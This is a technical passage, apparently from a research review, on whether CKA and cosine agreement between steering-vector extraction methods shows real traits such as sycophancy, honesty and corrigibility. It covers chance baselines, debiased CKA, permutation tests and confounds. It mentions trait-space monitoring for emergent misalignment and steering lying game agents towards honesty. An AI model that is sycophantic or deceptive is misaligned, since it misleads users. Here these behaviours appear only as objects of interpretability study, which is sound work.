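$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+n/\mathrm{PR}_A\right)\left(1+n/\mathrm{PR}_B\right)}}$$

When all dimensions have equal variance, PR equals the number of columns, and the formula gives the result that Chun and colleagues report for large matrices of independent normal numbers. The derivation assumes that the rows are independent and normal, and that the average of a ratio is close to the ratio of the averages. The second assumption makes the formula's value slightly too low when there are very few rows. With two traits, for instance, the actual score is always exactly 1.

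| Number of traits | PR = 4,096 | PR = 500 | PR = 50 | PR = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With 4,096 equal dimensions, the chance score for ten traits is about 0.998, and it falls to 0.7 only with about 1,755 traits. With a participation ratio (PR) of 50, the chance score for ten traits is about 0.83, and it falls to 0.7 with 22. A researcher who compares ten traits and gets 0.75 may therefore have found less agreement than random vectors would show.

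The number of traits is easy to report, but the chance level also depends on the participation ratio (PR). Van der Ben and colleagues compared layers using 171 emotions. With that many, unrelated vectors would score about 0.23 if the PR were 50 and about 0.96 if it were 4,096. Some pairs of layers scored as low as 0.33, so the true chance level was probably near the bottom of this range, which makes the scores close to 1 more informative.

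### Simulations with unrelated data

Tang and colleagues tested the effect by generating two independent sets of random normal numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. The linear CKA between them was 0.976, which matches the formula above (8,192/8,392). The researchers chose this size because it is typical of fingerprinting, and REEF uses 200 prompts.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* reports a simulation in which Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe kept one random matrix at 1,024 rows by 1,024 columns and widened the other from 10 columns to 250,000. By the formula, the CKA expected by chance rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. A researcher comparing representations of different widths with the same reference could easily conclude that the widest one matches best, when the difference comes from the number of columns.

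The scores are so high because of the diagonal of the Gram matrix. Take ten unrelated vectors, each with 4,096 independent entries of variance 1. Each diagonal entry of their Gram matrix is close to 4,096, while a typical off-diagonal entry is about 64 in size, so the diagonal makes up 99.8% of the sum of squares. The two methods' Gram matrices are then nearly identical, with one large number repeated down the diagonal and much smaller numbers elsewhere. Those smaller numbers show which traits resemble each other, but they hardly affect the score.

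### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out. CKA estimates an average over pairs of independently drawn rows, but as Chun and colleagues explain, the ordinary formula also pairs each row with itself. These extra terms become negligible as the number of rows grows and dominate when there are few. Song and colleagues derived an estimator without them in 2007, and Kornblith and colleagues adopted it in an updated version of their paper. For $n$ rows, it works as follows:

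1. Compute the Gram matrix $K=XX^\top$ and set its diagonal to zero.
2. Centre the remaining entries. For each $i\neq j$, compute

$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{\sum_\ell K_{i\ell}}{n-2}-\frac{\sum_k K_{kj}}{n-2}+\frac{\sum_{k,\ell}K_{k\ell}}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

   and leave the diagonal at zero. Every row of $\tilde K$ now adds up to zero.
3. Do the same for $Y$ to get $\tilde L$.
4. Multiply $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ entry by entry, add up the products and divide by $n(n-3)$.
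5. Repeat step 4 for $\tilde K$ with itself and for $\tilde L$ with itself. Divide the result of step 4 by the square root of the product of these two numbers.

The factor $n(n-3)$ cancels in the last step, so debiased CKA is the cosine between $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$. It can be negative, unlike ordinary CKA. In Tang and colleagues' simulation, the score for the unrelated data fell from 0.976 to 0.001.

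Debiased scores for unrelated traits can average close to zero and still be far from zero in a particular study. With $n$ traits, the zero row sums leave only $n(n-3)/2$ entries of $\tilde K$ free to vary, which is 35 for ten traits, 5 for five and 2 for four. If the off-diagonal entries behave like independent noise of equal size, a debiased score from ten unrelated traits has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so 0.7 would be very unlikely. The chance of exceeding 0.7 is about 6% with five unrelated traits and about 25% with four. These figures also come from calculations, and they suggest that debiasing makes a comparison of ten traits usable, but not a comparison of four.

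Debiased CKA can also come out too low. Chun and colleagues show that this happens when the columns are only a sample of a larger population, as when a brain recording picks up a few hundred neurons. If each neuron has the same variance, the expected score is roughly the true one multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{PR}_A-1}{Q_A}\right)\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{PR}_B-1}{Q_B}\right)}}$$

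where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the numbers of recorded neurons. With a PR of 300 and 200 neurons on each side, two perfectly aligned populations would score about 0.40. Researchers can record every hidden dimension of an open language model, so they can mostly avoid this problem, but it would return if they kept a random subset of dimensions to save memory.

Chun and colleagues compared the same visual areas in two monkeys, using an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling. The score was around 0.6 for V1, an early area with simple filters, and around 0.3 for IT, a later area that responds to objects. The low score for IT is not a reason to conclude that monkeys have no internal representation of objects. What counts as a high score depends on how well two good measurements of the same thing can agree, so 0.7 may be impossible to reach in one setting and easy in another.

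### Unrelated models that score 0.69

Random numbers are a very weak baseline, because two methods or models that process the same texts will usually have something in common that debiasing doesn't remove.

Tang and colleagues took seven pretrained language models, none derived from another, and gave them 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. They recorded the activation at the last token and computed debiased CKA for each pair of models. The scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, with an average of 0.69. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, and most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54. So two untrained networks can score close to 0.5 just because of their architectures and the texts, and ordinary training adds another 0.23 on average, even between unrelated models.

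They also tested REEF on 14 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of each of the seven. With ordinary CKA, unrelated models averaged 0.718 and related pairs averaged 0.843. Debiasing lowered the averages to 0.646 and 0.801, but the two groups still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.685 with an unrelated model and 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. Both pairs would fail a threshold of 0.7 and pass a threshold of 0.5.

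These matrices contain full activations for many prompts, so the numbers don't transfer directly to trait vectors, but they do show what a useful baseline looks like. To treat agreement between methods as evidence about sycophancy, a researcher needs to know how closely the same methods agree on texts that don't involve sycophancy, because almost any result would look impressive compared with random numbers.

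### What happens when the trait labels are shuffled?

Shuffling the labels gives a simple baseline for trait vectors. For example, we can relabel method B's evil vector as sycophancy, its sycophancy vector as hallucination, and so on. If the score stays the same, it is no evidence that the two methods agree about any particular trait.

For ordinary CKA with traits as rows, there is an exact formula for the average score over all possible relabellings:

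$$\overline{\mathrm{CKA}}=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}$$

Here $\mathrm{PR}_A$ is the participation ratio of method A's centred trait matrix, calculated from the eigenvalues of its Gram matrix. The formula follows because averaging a centred Gram matrix over all relabellings makes every trait equally far from every other. It doesn't require normal distributions or independent vectors, and calculating it takes no simulation. The largest PR for $n$ centred vectors is $n-1$, which they reach when they are perpendicular and equally long before centring. In that case the average is 1, so every relabelling must score 1. For debiased CKA, the average over all relabellings is always zero.

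*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* examined three sets of traits in three model families. Vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and for the Myers-Briggs personality types were nearly perpendicular, with an effective rank of 97% to 99% of the maximum. Effective rank measures how many independent directions the vectors span, and it has more than one definition. If the reported effective rank is close to the participation ratio after centring, shuffling the Big Five labels would give an average CKA of about 0.97 to 0.99, so correct labels could add at most 0.03. A third set, not designed to be independent, had an effective rank of 85%, and under the same assumption its shuffled scores would still average about 0.85.

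Other evidence on whether personality vectors are perpendicular is mixed. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also describes personality traits as approximately perpendicular directions, and *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found little overlap between Big Five directions obtained by linear regression. But *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that personality traits share a low-dimensional subspace, and *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim) found substantial dependence between Big Five steering directions in two models. These papers use different models and different ways of eliciting the traits, so their results may all be correct. The formula above gives the baseline for whichever vectors a researcher has, so using it doesn't require settling the general question.

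Some researchers also make the vectors perpendicular so that one trait doesn't interfere with another, but Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim found that steering one trait still changed others. Making the vectors perpendicular also forces CKA to 1 if they have equal lengths, so researchers should compare the methods before doing this.

A different problem arises when the trait vectors fall into two opposing clusters. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared directions for seven traits related to alignment. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) tended to point the same way, while sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence formed a cluster in roughly the opposite direction. The pattern was weakest in a Qwen model and clearest in a Gemma model. In the extreme case, all seven vectors would lie at two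 points, one for each cluster. PR would then be 1, and shuffling the labels would give an average score of only 1/6. Swapping the sycophancy and power-seeking vectors would not change the score, so a score near 1 would be well above chance but would show only that both methods separate the two clusters.

### Permutation tests and their limits

A permutation test uses shuffling to assess statistical significance. The researcher computes the score with the correct matching, then repeatedly shuffles the rows of one matrix and recomputes the score. The p-value is the share of orderings, including the correct one, that score at least as high as the correct one. If the p-value is small, the agreement depends on which row goes with which.

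*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* shows why the control is necessary. Murphy and his co-authors compared image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 images. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the images lowered ordinary CKA only slightly. For a second kind of recording, magnetoencephalography, shuffling did not change ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA was near zero for all the shuffled data and positive only for the correctly matched brain scans. Without the shuffled control, the ordinary scores would have looked like evidence that the classifiers and the brain process images similarly.

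When the rows are traits, the number of possible orderings limits how small the test's p-value can be. Five traits have 120 orderings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120 (about 0.008). Four traits have 24, so the minimum is about 0.042, and three have only 6, so the test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Ties raise the minimum further. In the extreme two-cluster case above, 144 of the 5,040 orderings of the seven traits give the same score as the correct one, so the p-value can't be lower than about 0.029.

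The p-value can also be small when agreement is negligible. If the correct ordering of the Big Five scores 0.985 and the other 119 orderings score between 0.96 and 0.98, the p-value is 0.008, but the correct ordering scores only slightly higher than the others. When the rows are prompts, the large number of rows has the same effect. For 1,000 prompts, a correlation of 0.1 between two sets of readings gives a p-value of about 0.002 and a CKA of 0.01. The average shuffled score is therefore worth reporting next to the p-value.

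In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a permutation test to compare models. They gave four instruction-tuned models 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions, matched for length. For each pair of models they computed linear CKA with prompts as rows, then shuffled the prompts so that the rows no longer corresponded between the two models. No shuffled run reached the unshuffled score for any pair, and they report p < 0.001.

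This rules out the possibility that the scores are high only because of the matrices' shape, but it doesn't show what the models agree on. Shuffling all 1,000 prompts mixes the harmful requests with the harmless ones, so the test would give a significant result even if the models shared only a separation between the two groups. Shuffling within each group would keep that separation and test whether the models also agree about individual prompts. For a trait, the equivalent is to shuffle the texts with the trait and the texts without it separately.

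### Scores that change when function does not

Even a score well above chance may be weak evidence of what a network does. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues showed in 2023 that moving a subset of the data points can change CKA, and that one can raise or lower the score almost at will without changing how the network behaves.

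A single outlier can push CKA above 0.7. Suppose two trait vectors give uncorrelated readings with a standard deviation of 1 on 99 of 100 prompts. On the last prompt, perhaps because of a formatting error, both readings are 25. CKA is then about 0.74, and without that prompt it would be 0. Debiasing is not designed to correct this, because both methods really do place that prompt far from the rest. Plotting the two sets of readings against each other would reveal the outlier.

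A CKA score can be equally uninformative when a network is trained to raise it. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, trained a network to recognise imagined movements from brain-wave recordings, and added a term to the training objective that rewards high CKA between people. CKA rose on the training batches, but when they gave the term its largest weight, agreement between people on new data fell from 0.153 to 0.135, measured by the correlation between their tables of distances. The drop is small and the results varied a lot between training runs, so it is safer to conclude that the term didn't help than that it did harm.

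CKA can be tested more directly where the right answer is known. In *System identification of neural systems* (2023), Han, Poggio and Cheung used an artificial network in place of a brain, so they knew which system had produced the activity. They checked whether linear CKA could identify the correct model from that activity. According to the paper on biased CKA by Murphy and his co-authors, it could do so reasonably well, but only under unrealistically ideal conditions. Someone who extracts a trait vector and wants to know whether it matches what the model uses faces a similar task, except that nobody knows the right answer for a real trait.

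Low scores are no more decisive. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that there are pairs of networks that compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero. Unequal scaling is enough to cause this. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activity over the test inputs is uncorrelated and equally variable. In one network the first neuron's activity is ten times larger, and the next layer divides it by ten. In the other network the same is true of the second neuron. The outputs are identical, but

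$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2\times10^2}{10^4+1}\approx0.02$$

because each network's Gram matrix mostly reflects a different neuron.

*Contravariance Theory* shows that high linear CKA implies high similarity by a scaled Procrustes measure, which means rotating and rescaling one matrix brings it close to the other. This is guaranteed only for the sampled rows, unless those rows are enough to determine the behaviour on the whole task.

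## Could the methods agree although the trait is not what they found?

Treating a CKA score of 0.7 as evidence for the trait assumes that the extraction methods make different errors. On a single contrast set they often don't, because several of the formulas start from the difference between the two class means. If the texts with the trait are also longer or formatted differently, the length or formatting affects every vector, and the methods can agree almost perfectly on something that isn't the trait.

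### One mean difference in several formulas

Write $\delta_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ for the difference within pair $i$, $D$ for the mean of these differences and $C$ for their covariance. The difference of means is simply $D$. For the first principal component of the pair differences, the relevant matrix is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \delta_i\delta_i^\top = DD^\top + C$$

PCA uses this whole matrix if it doesn't subtract the mean first. Reversing a random half of the pairs has nearly the same effect, because their mean is then close to zero and subtracting it changes little.

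Let $c_1$ be the largest eigenvalue of $C$, and $\theta$ the angle between $D$ and the top component. Measured along $D$, the matrix has a value of at least $\lVert D\rVert^2$, and the top component must do at least as well. It gets $\lVert D\rVert^2\cos^2\theta$ from $DD^\top$ and at most $c_1$ from $C$, so

$$\cos^2\theta \ge 1-\frac{c_1}{\lVert D\rVert^2}$$

With hidden dimensions as rows, CKA is close to this squared cosine. The score is therefore about 0.7 or more when $\lVert D\rVert^2$ is at least 3.3 times $c_1$, whatever $D$ consists of. PCA that subtracts the mean depends only on $C$ and can give a completely different direction. When Im and Li plotted activations for corrigibility, the difference of means and a probe gave similar directions that separated the two classes, but neither kind of principal component separated them.

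A logistic probe depends on $D$ too. Suppose training adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the average loss, and the classes are equally large. If $\lambda$ is very large, the weights stay near zero, the predicted probability stays near one half for every text, and the solution is approximately

$$w\approx\frac{D}{4\lambda}$$

which points along $D$. Im and Li prove a related result for a probe without a penalty. If its weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent points exactly along the difference of means. Later steps may move well away from it, especially when there are few texts.

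Linear discriminant analysis gives the direction $v=\Sigma_w^{-1}D$, where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance within each class. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to noisy directions. Suppose two dimensions have within-class variances of 100 and 1, and $D=(1,1)$. The discriminant is then $(0.01, 1)$, and its squared cosine with $D$ is only 0.51. The discriminant and $D$ would fail a threshold of 0.7, but they still wouldn't be independent evidence, because the discriminant is calculated from $D$ and generally inherits any confound in it.

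No formula like these relates sparse autoencoder features or vectors trained by gradient descent to $D$, but they can still pick up the same confound from the same texts. If length separates the labelled texts better than sycophancy does, the feature chosen for separating them best will be a length feature. Training a vector to make the sycophantic answers more probable also rewards whatever else those answers have in common.

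### Meaningless labels can give 0.95

An extreme case shows how much agreement the formulas can produce by themselves. Suppose the activations for 200 texts are pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, with equal variance in every direction. If we label a random half of the texts "sycophantic" and the rest "candid", there is no trait for the methods to find.

Let $X$ be the $n\times d$ matrix of activations, $y$ the list of labels (+1 or −1) and $K=XX^\top$ the Gram matrix. The difference of means is $D=\tfrac{2}{n}X^\top y$. For the probe, take the minimum-norm classifier, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every text exactly its label:

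$$w=X^\top K^{-1}y$$

The cosine between the two vectors is then

$$\cos(D,w)=\frac{n}{\sqrt{(y^\top K y)\,(y^\top K^{-1}y)}}$$

If the noise has variance 1, $y^\top Ky$ averages $nd$ and $y^\top K^{-1}y$ averages $n/(d-n-1)$. Substituting these averages gives

$$\cos(D,w)\approx\sqrt{\frac{d-n-1}{d}}=\sqrt{\frac{3895}{4096}}\approx0.975$$

The squared cosine is about 0.95. This is a calculation, not an experiment on a language model.

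The minimum-norm classifier is a reasonable stand-in for a probe trained without regularisation. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020) explain in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* that when a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. Normally distributed data can almost always be separated this way once there are more than $n+2$ dimensions. When the dimensions greatly outnumber the texts, every training text usually lies on the edge of the gap, according to *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020). The maximum-margin classifier is then the same as the minimum-norm classifier.

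Testing the vectors on new texts would reveal the problem, because both would classify them no better than chance. The 200 labelled texts would hide it. The probe separates them perfectly, and the difference of means separates nearly all of them because each text contributed to its own class mean. CKA would still be about 0.95 with new prompts as rows, since two vectors that nearly coincide give nearly the same readings even when those readings are unrelated to the trait. Researchers therefore need to check accuracy on held-out texts as well as agreement.

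Two formulas applied to the same activations give related vectors, so their chance agreement is higher than the squared cosine of about 0.0002 expected for two unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions. A better baseline comes from shuffling the trait labels among the texts, extracting both vectors again and computing their similarity, which is 0.95 in this example. Shuffling the rows of the finished matrices would not give this baseline, because it doesn't repeat the extraction.

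Real activations don't have equal variance in every direction, so the agreement on random labels will be lower. If ten directions held half of the variance and the other 4,086 split the rest equally, the same calculation would give a squared cosine of about 0.50. Strong regularisation would bring the probe back towards $D$ and the score towards 1. So a training setting that has nothing to do with the trait can affect whether a probe and a difference of means pass 0.7.

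### Confounds that every method inherits

Noise at least averages out as the contrast set grows. A confound doesn't, because it is a consistent difference between the two classes. Write the mean difference as

$$D=t+c$$

where $t$ comes from the trait and $c$ from everything else that distinguishes the positive texts. Suppose $t$ and $c$ are perpendicular and $c$ is twice as long. Two methods that both return $D$ then have a cosine of 1 with each other and a squared cosine of 0.2 with the trait direction. Adding more texts of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of $t+c$.

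The persona-vector pipeline could make $c$ large. Answers written under the sycophantic system prompts may be longer, open with praise or repeat words from the prompt, and averaging over the answer's tokens includes these features. Using five wordings of each prompt makes the vector less dependent on any one phrase. But all five positive prompts give the same kind of instruction, so $D$ may represent the instruction to agree as well as the tendency to agree.

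According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a pair difference generally combines several concepts, which may not be perpendicular to one another. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, argue that irrelevant features in the texts get into both probes and differences of means. They tried to remove them by keeping only the autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the classes, then extracting the vectors again. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of steering rose from 16% to 26% for the difference of means and from 16% to 20% for the probe, each at its best setting. With 50 test prompts per concept, those gains are five and two prompts, so the evidence is thin. The filter also can't remove a systematic confound. If the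 sycophantic texts are much longer, for example, it will keep a feature for length.

A confound can make the methods agree more on a worse contrast set. Suppose the texts are multiple-choice questions ending in an answer letter, and the sycophantic option is always A. Each pair difference is then $t+\ell$, where $\ell$ is the difference between ending on A and ending on B. The difference of means and uncentred PCA both return $t+\ell$, so the cosine between their results is 1.

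Randomising the letters leaves only $t$ in the difference of means, because $\ell$ enters half of the pairs with a plus sign and half with a minus sign, and so cancels. But PCA squares the differences, which removes the signs, and its matrix becomes $tt^\top+\ell\ell^\top$. If $\ell$ is longer than $t$ and perpendicular to it, the principal component becomes the letter direction, and the cosine between the methods drops from 1 to 0. A researcher who judged the two contrast sets by agreement would choose the one with the confound. Im and Li didn't test this, but the letters may also be why their principal components failed to separate the corrigibility answers.

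### Vectors that follow the answer letter

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector represents the meaning of an answer or its letter. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the setting. They extracted difference-of-means vectors from four models while A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Then they kept each vector fixed and changed which letter stood for which label. A vector extracted to favour "expected" should now favour the new letter for "expected" if it represents the meaning, but should still favour C if it represents the letter.

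With the original letters, steering raised the log-likelihood of the intended answer relative to the alternative by 4.63. When A, B and C stood for expected, taboo and normal, steering still raised the old letters by 3.00 but lowered the intended meanings by 0.33. The letter effect was larger than the meaning effect under all five reassignments. Gao and colleagues then changed the symbols to X/Y/Z or 1/2/3 and reordered the rows. The effect followed the symbol's place in its sequence (C, Z or 3) more than its row on the page. They call this the extraction index.

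They got the same pattern in three models with a variant of Inference-Time Intervention, which changes selected attention heads instead of the residual stream. This replication shows that the result doesn't depend on one place in the network. But the two methods can go wrong in the same way, because the variant also adds differences between class means, extracted under the same assignment of letters, and uses a probe only to choose the heads.

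The letter effect is common but not universal. In the test that also varied symbols and rows, meaning had a larger effect than the letter for Qwen, by 0.65. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the letter again had the larger effect on average, but meaning again had the larger effect for Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements about actions, meaning had the larger effect under all five reassignments. Difference-of-means vectors therefore don't always represent answer letters, but we can't tell from their agreement with each other when they do.

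The letter effect nearly disappeared when Gao and colleagues took the activations from the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options. Measured as the difference between answer probabilities, it fell from 0.218 to 0.004. Extracting vectors at that earlier point could therefore avoid the effect, but it may also weaken steering. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only the source texts and the token position, keeping the later intervention fixed, and steering success changed substantially across three models. The strongest vectors came from positions where the model was about to produce or continue the behaviour. In a multiple-choice test, the model has just read the options at that point.

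Their analysis also shows that two vectors can score as highly similar yet have very different effects. They split each vector into a component that influences the choice between answer symbols and a remainder. The component had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the answer letters, while the remainder had 84.6% of the squared length and kept 1.0% of the effect. These figures imply a squared cosine of about 0.85 between the full vector and the remainder, so the two would pass a similarity threshold of 0.7 despite this difference in effect.

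A vector's measured effect can also differ between multiple-choice questions and free text. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for Llama-2 chat models on both, using ratings to score the open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice sycophancy score by 0.48 but raised rated sycophancy by 1.11. The scales differ, so only the direction of the effects is comparable. The multiple-choice result would have led to rejecting a vector that did increase sycophancy in open-ended answers. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice scores and no clear effect on written answers.

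### Vectors that follow the model's own preferred answer

Shuffling the letters doesn't remove the confound if it is in the answers themselves. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that vectors for correctness, safety and social bias mostly track how much probability the model assigns to each answer. Correct answers are often already the more probable ones, so correctness and probability are easy to confuse.

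They separated correctness from probability by choosing the training pairs. One set of probes was trained only on pairs in which the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and another only on pairs in which the wrong answer was more probable. The labels were "correct" and "wrong" in both cases. The baseline selected answers by average log-probability. On the same held-out questions, the first set of probes beat the baseline and the second fell below it in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

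They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model gave the higher probability. In Qwen2.5-7B, these probes selected the correct answer to 78% of held-out science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline. Probes trained on the pairs with the largest probability gaps selected it for 79%. Success at picking correct answers is therefore weak evidence that a probe has learned correctness.

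The difference of means has the same problem. Yu and colleagues computed a correct-minus-wrong vector from each kind of pair and found that the two pointed in nearly opposite directions when projected onto two principal components. The projection may exaggerate this, since the vectors have thousands of other dimensions. In a steering experiment on Gemma-3-4B, one fixed vector favoured whichever answer had already been more probable under the model, whether it was correct or wrong.

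If answer probability affects both a probe and a difference of means, their agreement can't rule out that both found answer probability rather than the trait. These experiments concern answers to fixed questions, and it isn't clear how far the result extends to vectors from freely written text. The risk seems greatest when researchers extract a trait from multiple-choice answers and the model strongly prefers one answer. A vector for risk-taking could then largely represent the answer the model would give anyway, with the sign depending on whether the model is cautious or bold by default.

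### Comparing vectors with autoencoder features

Another way to look for confounds is to break a vector into features and see what they represent. Shukla did this for 950 concepts and almost never found the matching concept feature. Vectors from the analytical methods appeared to align with some features, but mostly those for formatting and syntax. Gradient-trained vectors had the largest effects on behaviour and were nearly perpendicular to the concept features.

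Formatting is just the kind of thing that several methods would inherit from one contrast set, so this fits the worry about shared confounds. But the result depends on the quality of the autoencoder's features, and an autoencoder can also give a misleading breakdown of a perfectly good vector, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*

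Mayne and colleagues studied a corrigibility vector made from 340 pairs in Gemma 2 2B, the same small model that Shukla used. An autoencoder learns to rebuild ordinary activations, which are much longer than steering vectors and contain components that are present whatever the text. Subtracting one class's activations from the other's to make a steering vector removes those components. When the corrigibility vector went through the autoencoder, the strongest feature had an activation of 95.04. With a vector of zeros, the same feature had an activation of 89.06, and most of the other top features matched too. The vector's breakdown into features therefore mainly reflected constants inside the autoencoder. Making the vector longer didn't solve this, because it didn't restore the missing components.

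Autoencoders also can't represent a feature that a vector reduces, because they allow only positive activations. Of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. When the autoencoder broke down the vector, it left these features out or replaced them with unrelated ones that point the opposite way.

A test that runs steering vectors directly through an autoencoder could therefore miss the right concept even when the vector contains it. It could also report formatting features that would appear for a vector of zeros. Mayne and colleagues suggest breaking down the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the results. This would avoid both problems but introduce two sets of reconstruction errors. Until somebody repeats the 950-concept test that way, its low recovery rate is a reason to doubt that agreement implies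 a concept, but not strong evidence that the concepts are missing.

### Making the errors independent

Using different texts does more to make errors independent than using different formulas. Suppose two contrast sets give the mean differences $t+c_1$ and $t+c_2$. If the two confounds are equally long, and perpendicular to each other and to $t$, the cosine between the vectors is

$$\frac{\lVert t\rVert^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2+\lVert c\rVert^2}$$

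where $\lVert c\rVert$ is the length of either confound. This is the share of each vector's squared length that comes from the trait. When the confound was twice as long as the trait, two methods on one contrast set had a cosine of 1. Two sets with separate confounds of that length would have a cosine of 0.2. To reach a squared cosine of 0.7, the trait would have to account for about 84% of the squared length.

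Splitting one contrast set in half is not enough, because both halves of a sycophancy set would still contain the same system prompts, answer format and tendency towards longer answers. The split does detect the problem in the random-label example, because vectors from two separate samples of noise are close to perpendicular.

The sets should therefore differ in how they bring out the trait. One vector could come from answers under a system prompt, another from stories about a sycophantic character, and a third from multiple-choice questions in which each letter marks the sycophantic answer equally often. The topics should differ too. If a vector from conversations about politics matches one from conversations about medical advice, opinions about politics can't explain the match. Matching the lengths of positive and negative texts would remove length as a confound, but would leave any confounds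 that nobody thought to match.

A vector should also be tested on cases where it has nothing to correct. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) takes steering meant to repair faulty reasoning and tests it on other rules that the model already applies correctly. The paper reports that the steering often pushed the model towards one label everywhere, which had looked like better reasoning on the original benchmark. A similar test for sycophancy would include questions where the user is right, because if every user in the test is wrong, a vector that merely makes the model say "yes" would look the same as a vector for sycophancy.

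Some overlap between contrast sets is hard to avoid. If one language model writes all the sets and another judges all the answers, every set will reflect the same writing style and standard for sycophancy. If the judge scores polite answers as sycophantic, each vector would include politeness, whatever the format or topic. Using a different writer and judge for at least one set, or texts written by people, would make the vectors less likely to share that error.

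## How far do extraction methods agree in practice, and does agreement predict behaviour?

Published comparisons of extraction methods mostly report cosines rather than linear CKA, and these cosines range from −0.54 to 0.99. When the rows are hidden dimensions, the squared cosine approximates the CKA score well, so squared values appear below next to the cosines. They can't be used to estimate the score when the rows are prompts or traits, because that score also depends on the activations or on the other traits in the set.

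### A difference of means and a probe

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared a difference of means with a logistic-regression probe for honesty and compassion. For honesty, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asks about it. They used two system prompts that differed only in the closing instruction, which was either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. For compassion, they collected a caring and a dismissive answer to each of 50 emotionally difficult messages. They averaged the activations over each answer and used the same averages for both methods.

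| Trait | Model | Mean cosine over layers | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Compassion | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Honesty | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Honesty | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Honesty in Qwen, at about 0.64, is the only case below 0.7. (The true figure may be slightly higher, because squaring an average understates the average square.) Herbster and colleagues attribute the low value to overlap between Qwen's honest and dishonest answers. When classes overlap, a classifier can gain accuracy by turning away from the line between the two means. On this explanation, the low score reflects a harder classification problem and doesn't show that Qwen has no honesty direction. A cut-off of 0.7 would have rejected the probe's vector, yet steering with it made Qwen more honest on MASK, an honesty benchmark. In the social-deduction game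 Among Us, where the impostors win by lying, the other players won more often when the researchers steered the impostors towards honesty.

The high scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. The random-label calculation in the previous section gives a cosine of about 0.99 for 100 labelled answers in 8,192 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.3-70B. The true baseline is probably lower because real activations don't vary equally in every direction, but finding it would require shuffling the labels and extracting both vectors again.

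Even the same vector, which has a similarity score of 1 with itself, can have effects of different sizes depending on which tokens it is added to. With the deflecting prompt, Llama's answers averaged 24 out of 100 for honesty. Adding the honesty vector at every token, including those in the prompt, raised the average to 75. Adding it only while the model wrote its answer, with the same coefficient and at the same layer, raised the average to only 38.

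### A difference of means and a principal component

Agreement is much lower when the second formula is a principal component. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* made this comparison for five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, the researchers wrote 50 pairs of prompts, such as a request for a professional email paired with one for a text to a friend. They extracted both vectors from the same activations at the middle layer, steered with each, and scored the outputs with existing text classifiers. The last column of the table gives Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The paper treats absolute values below 0.2 as negligible.

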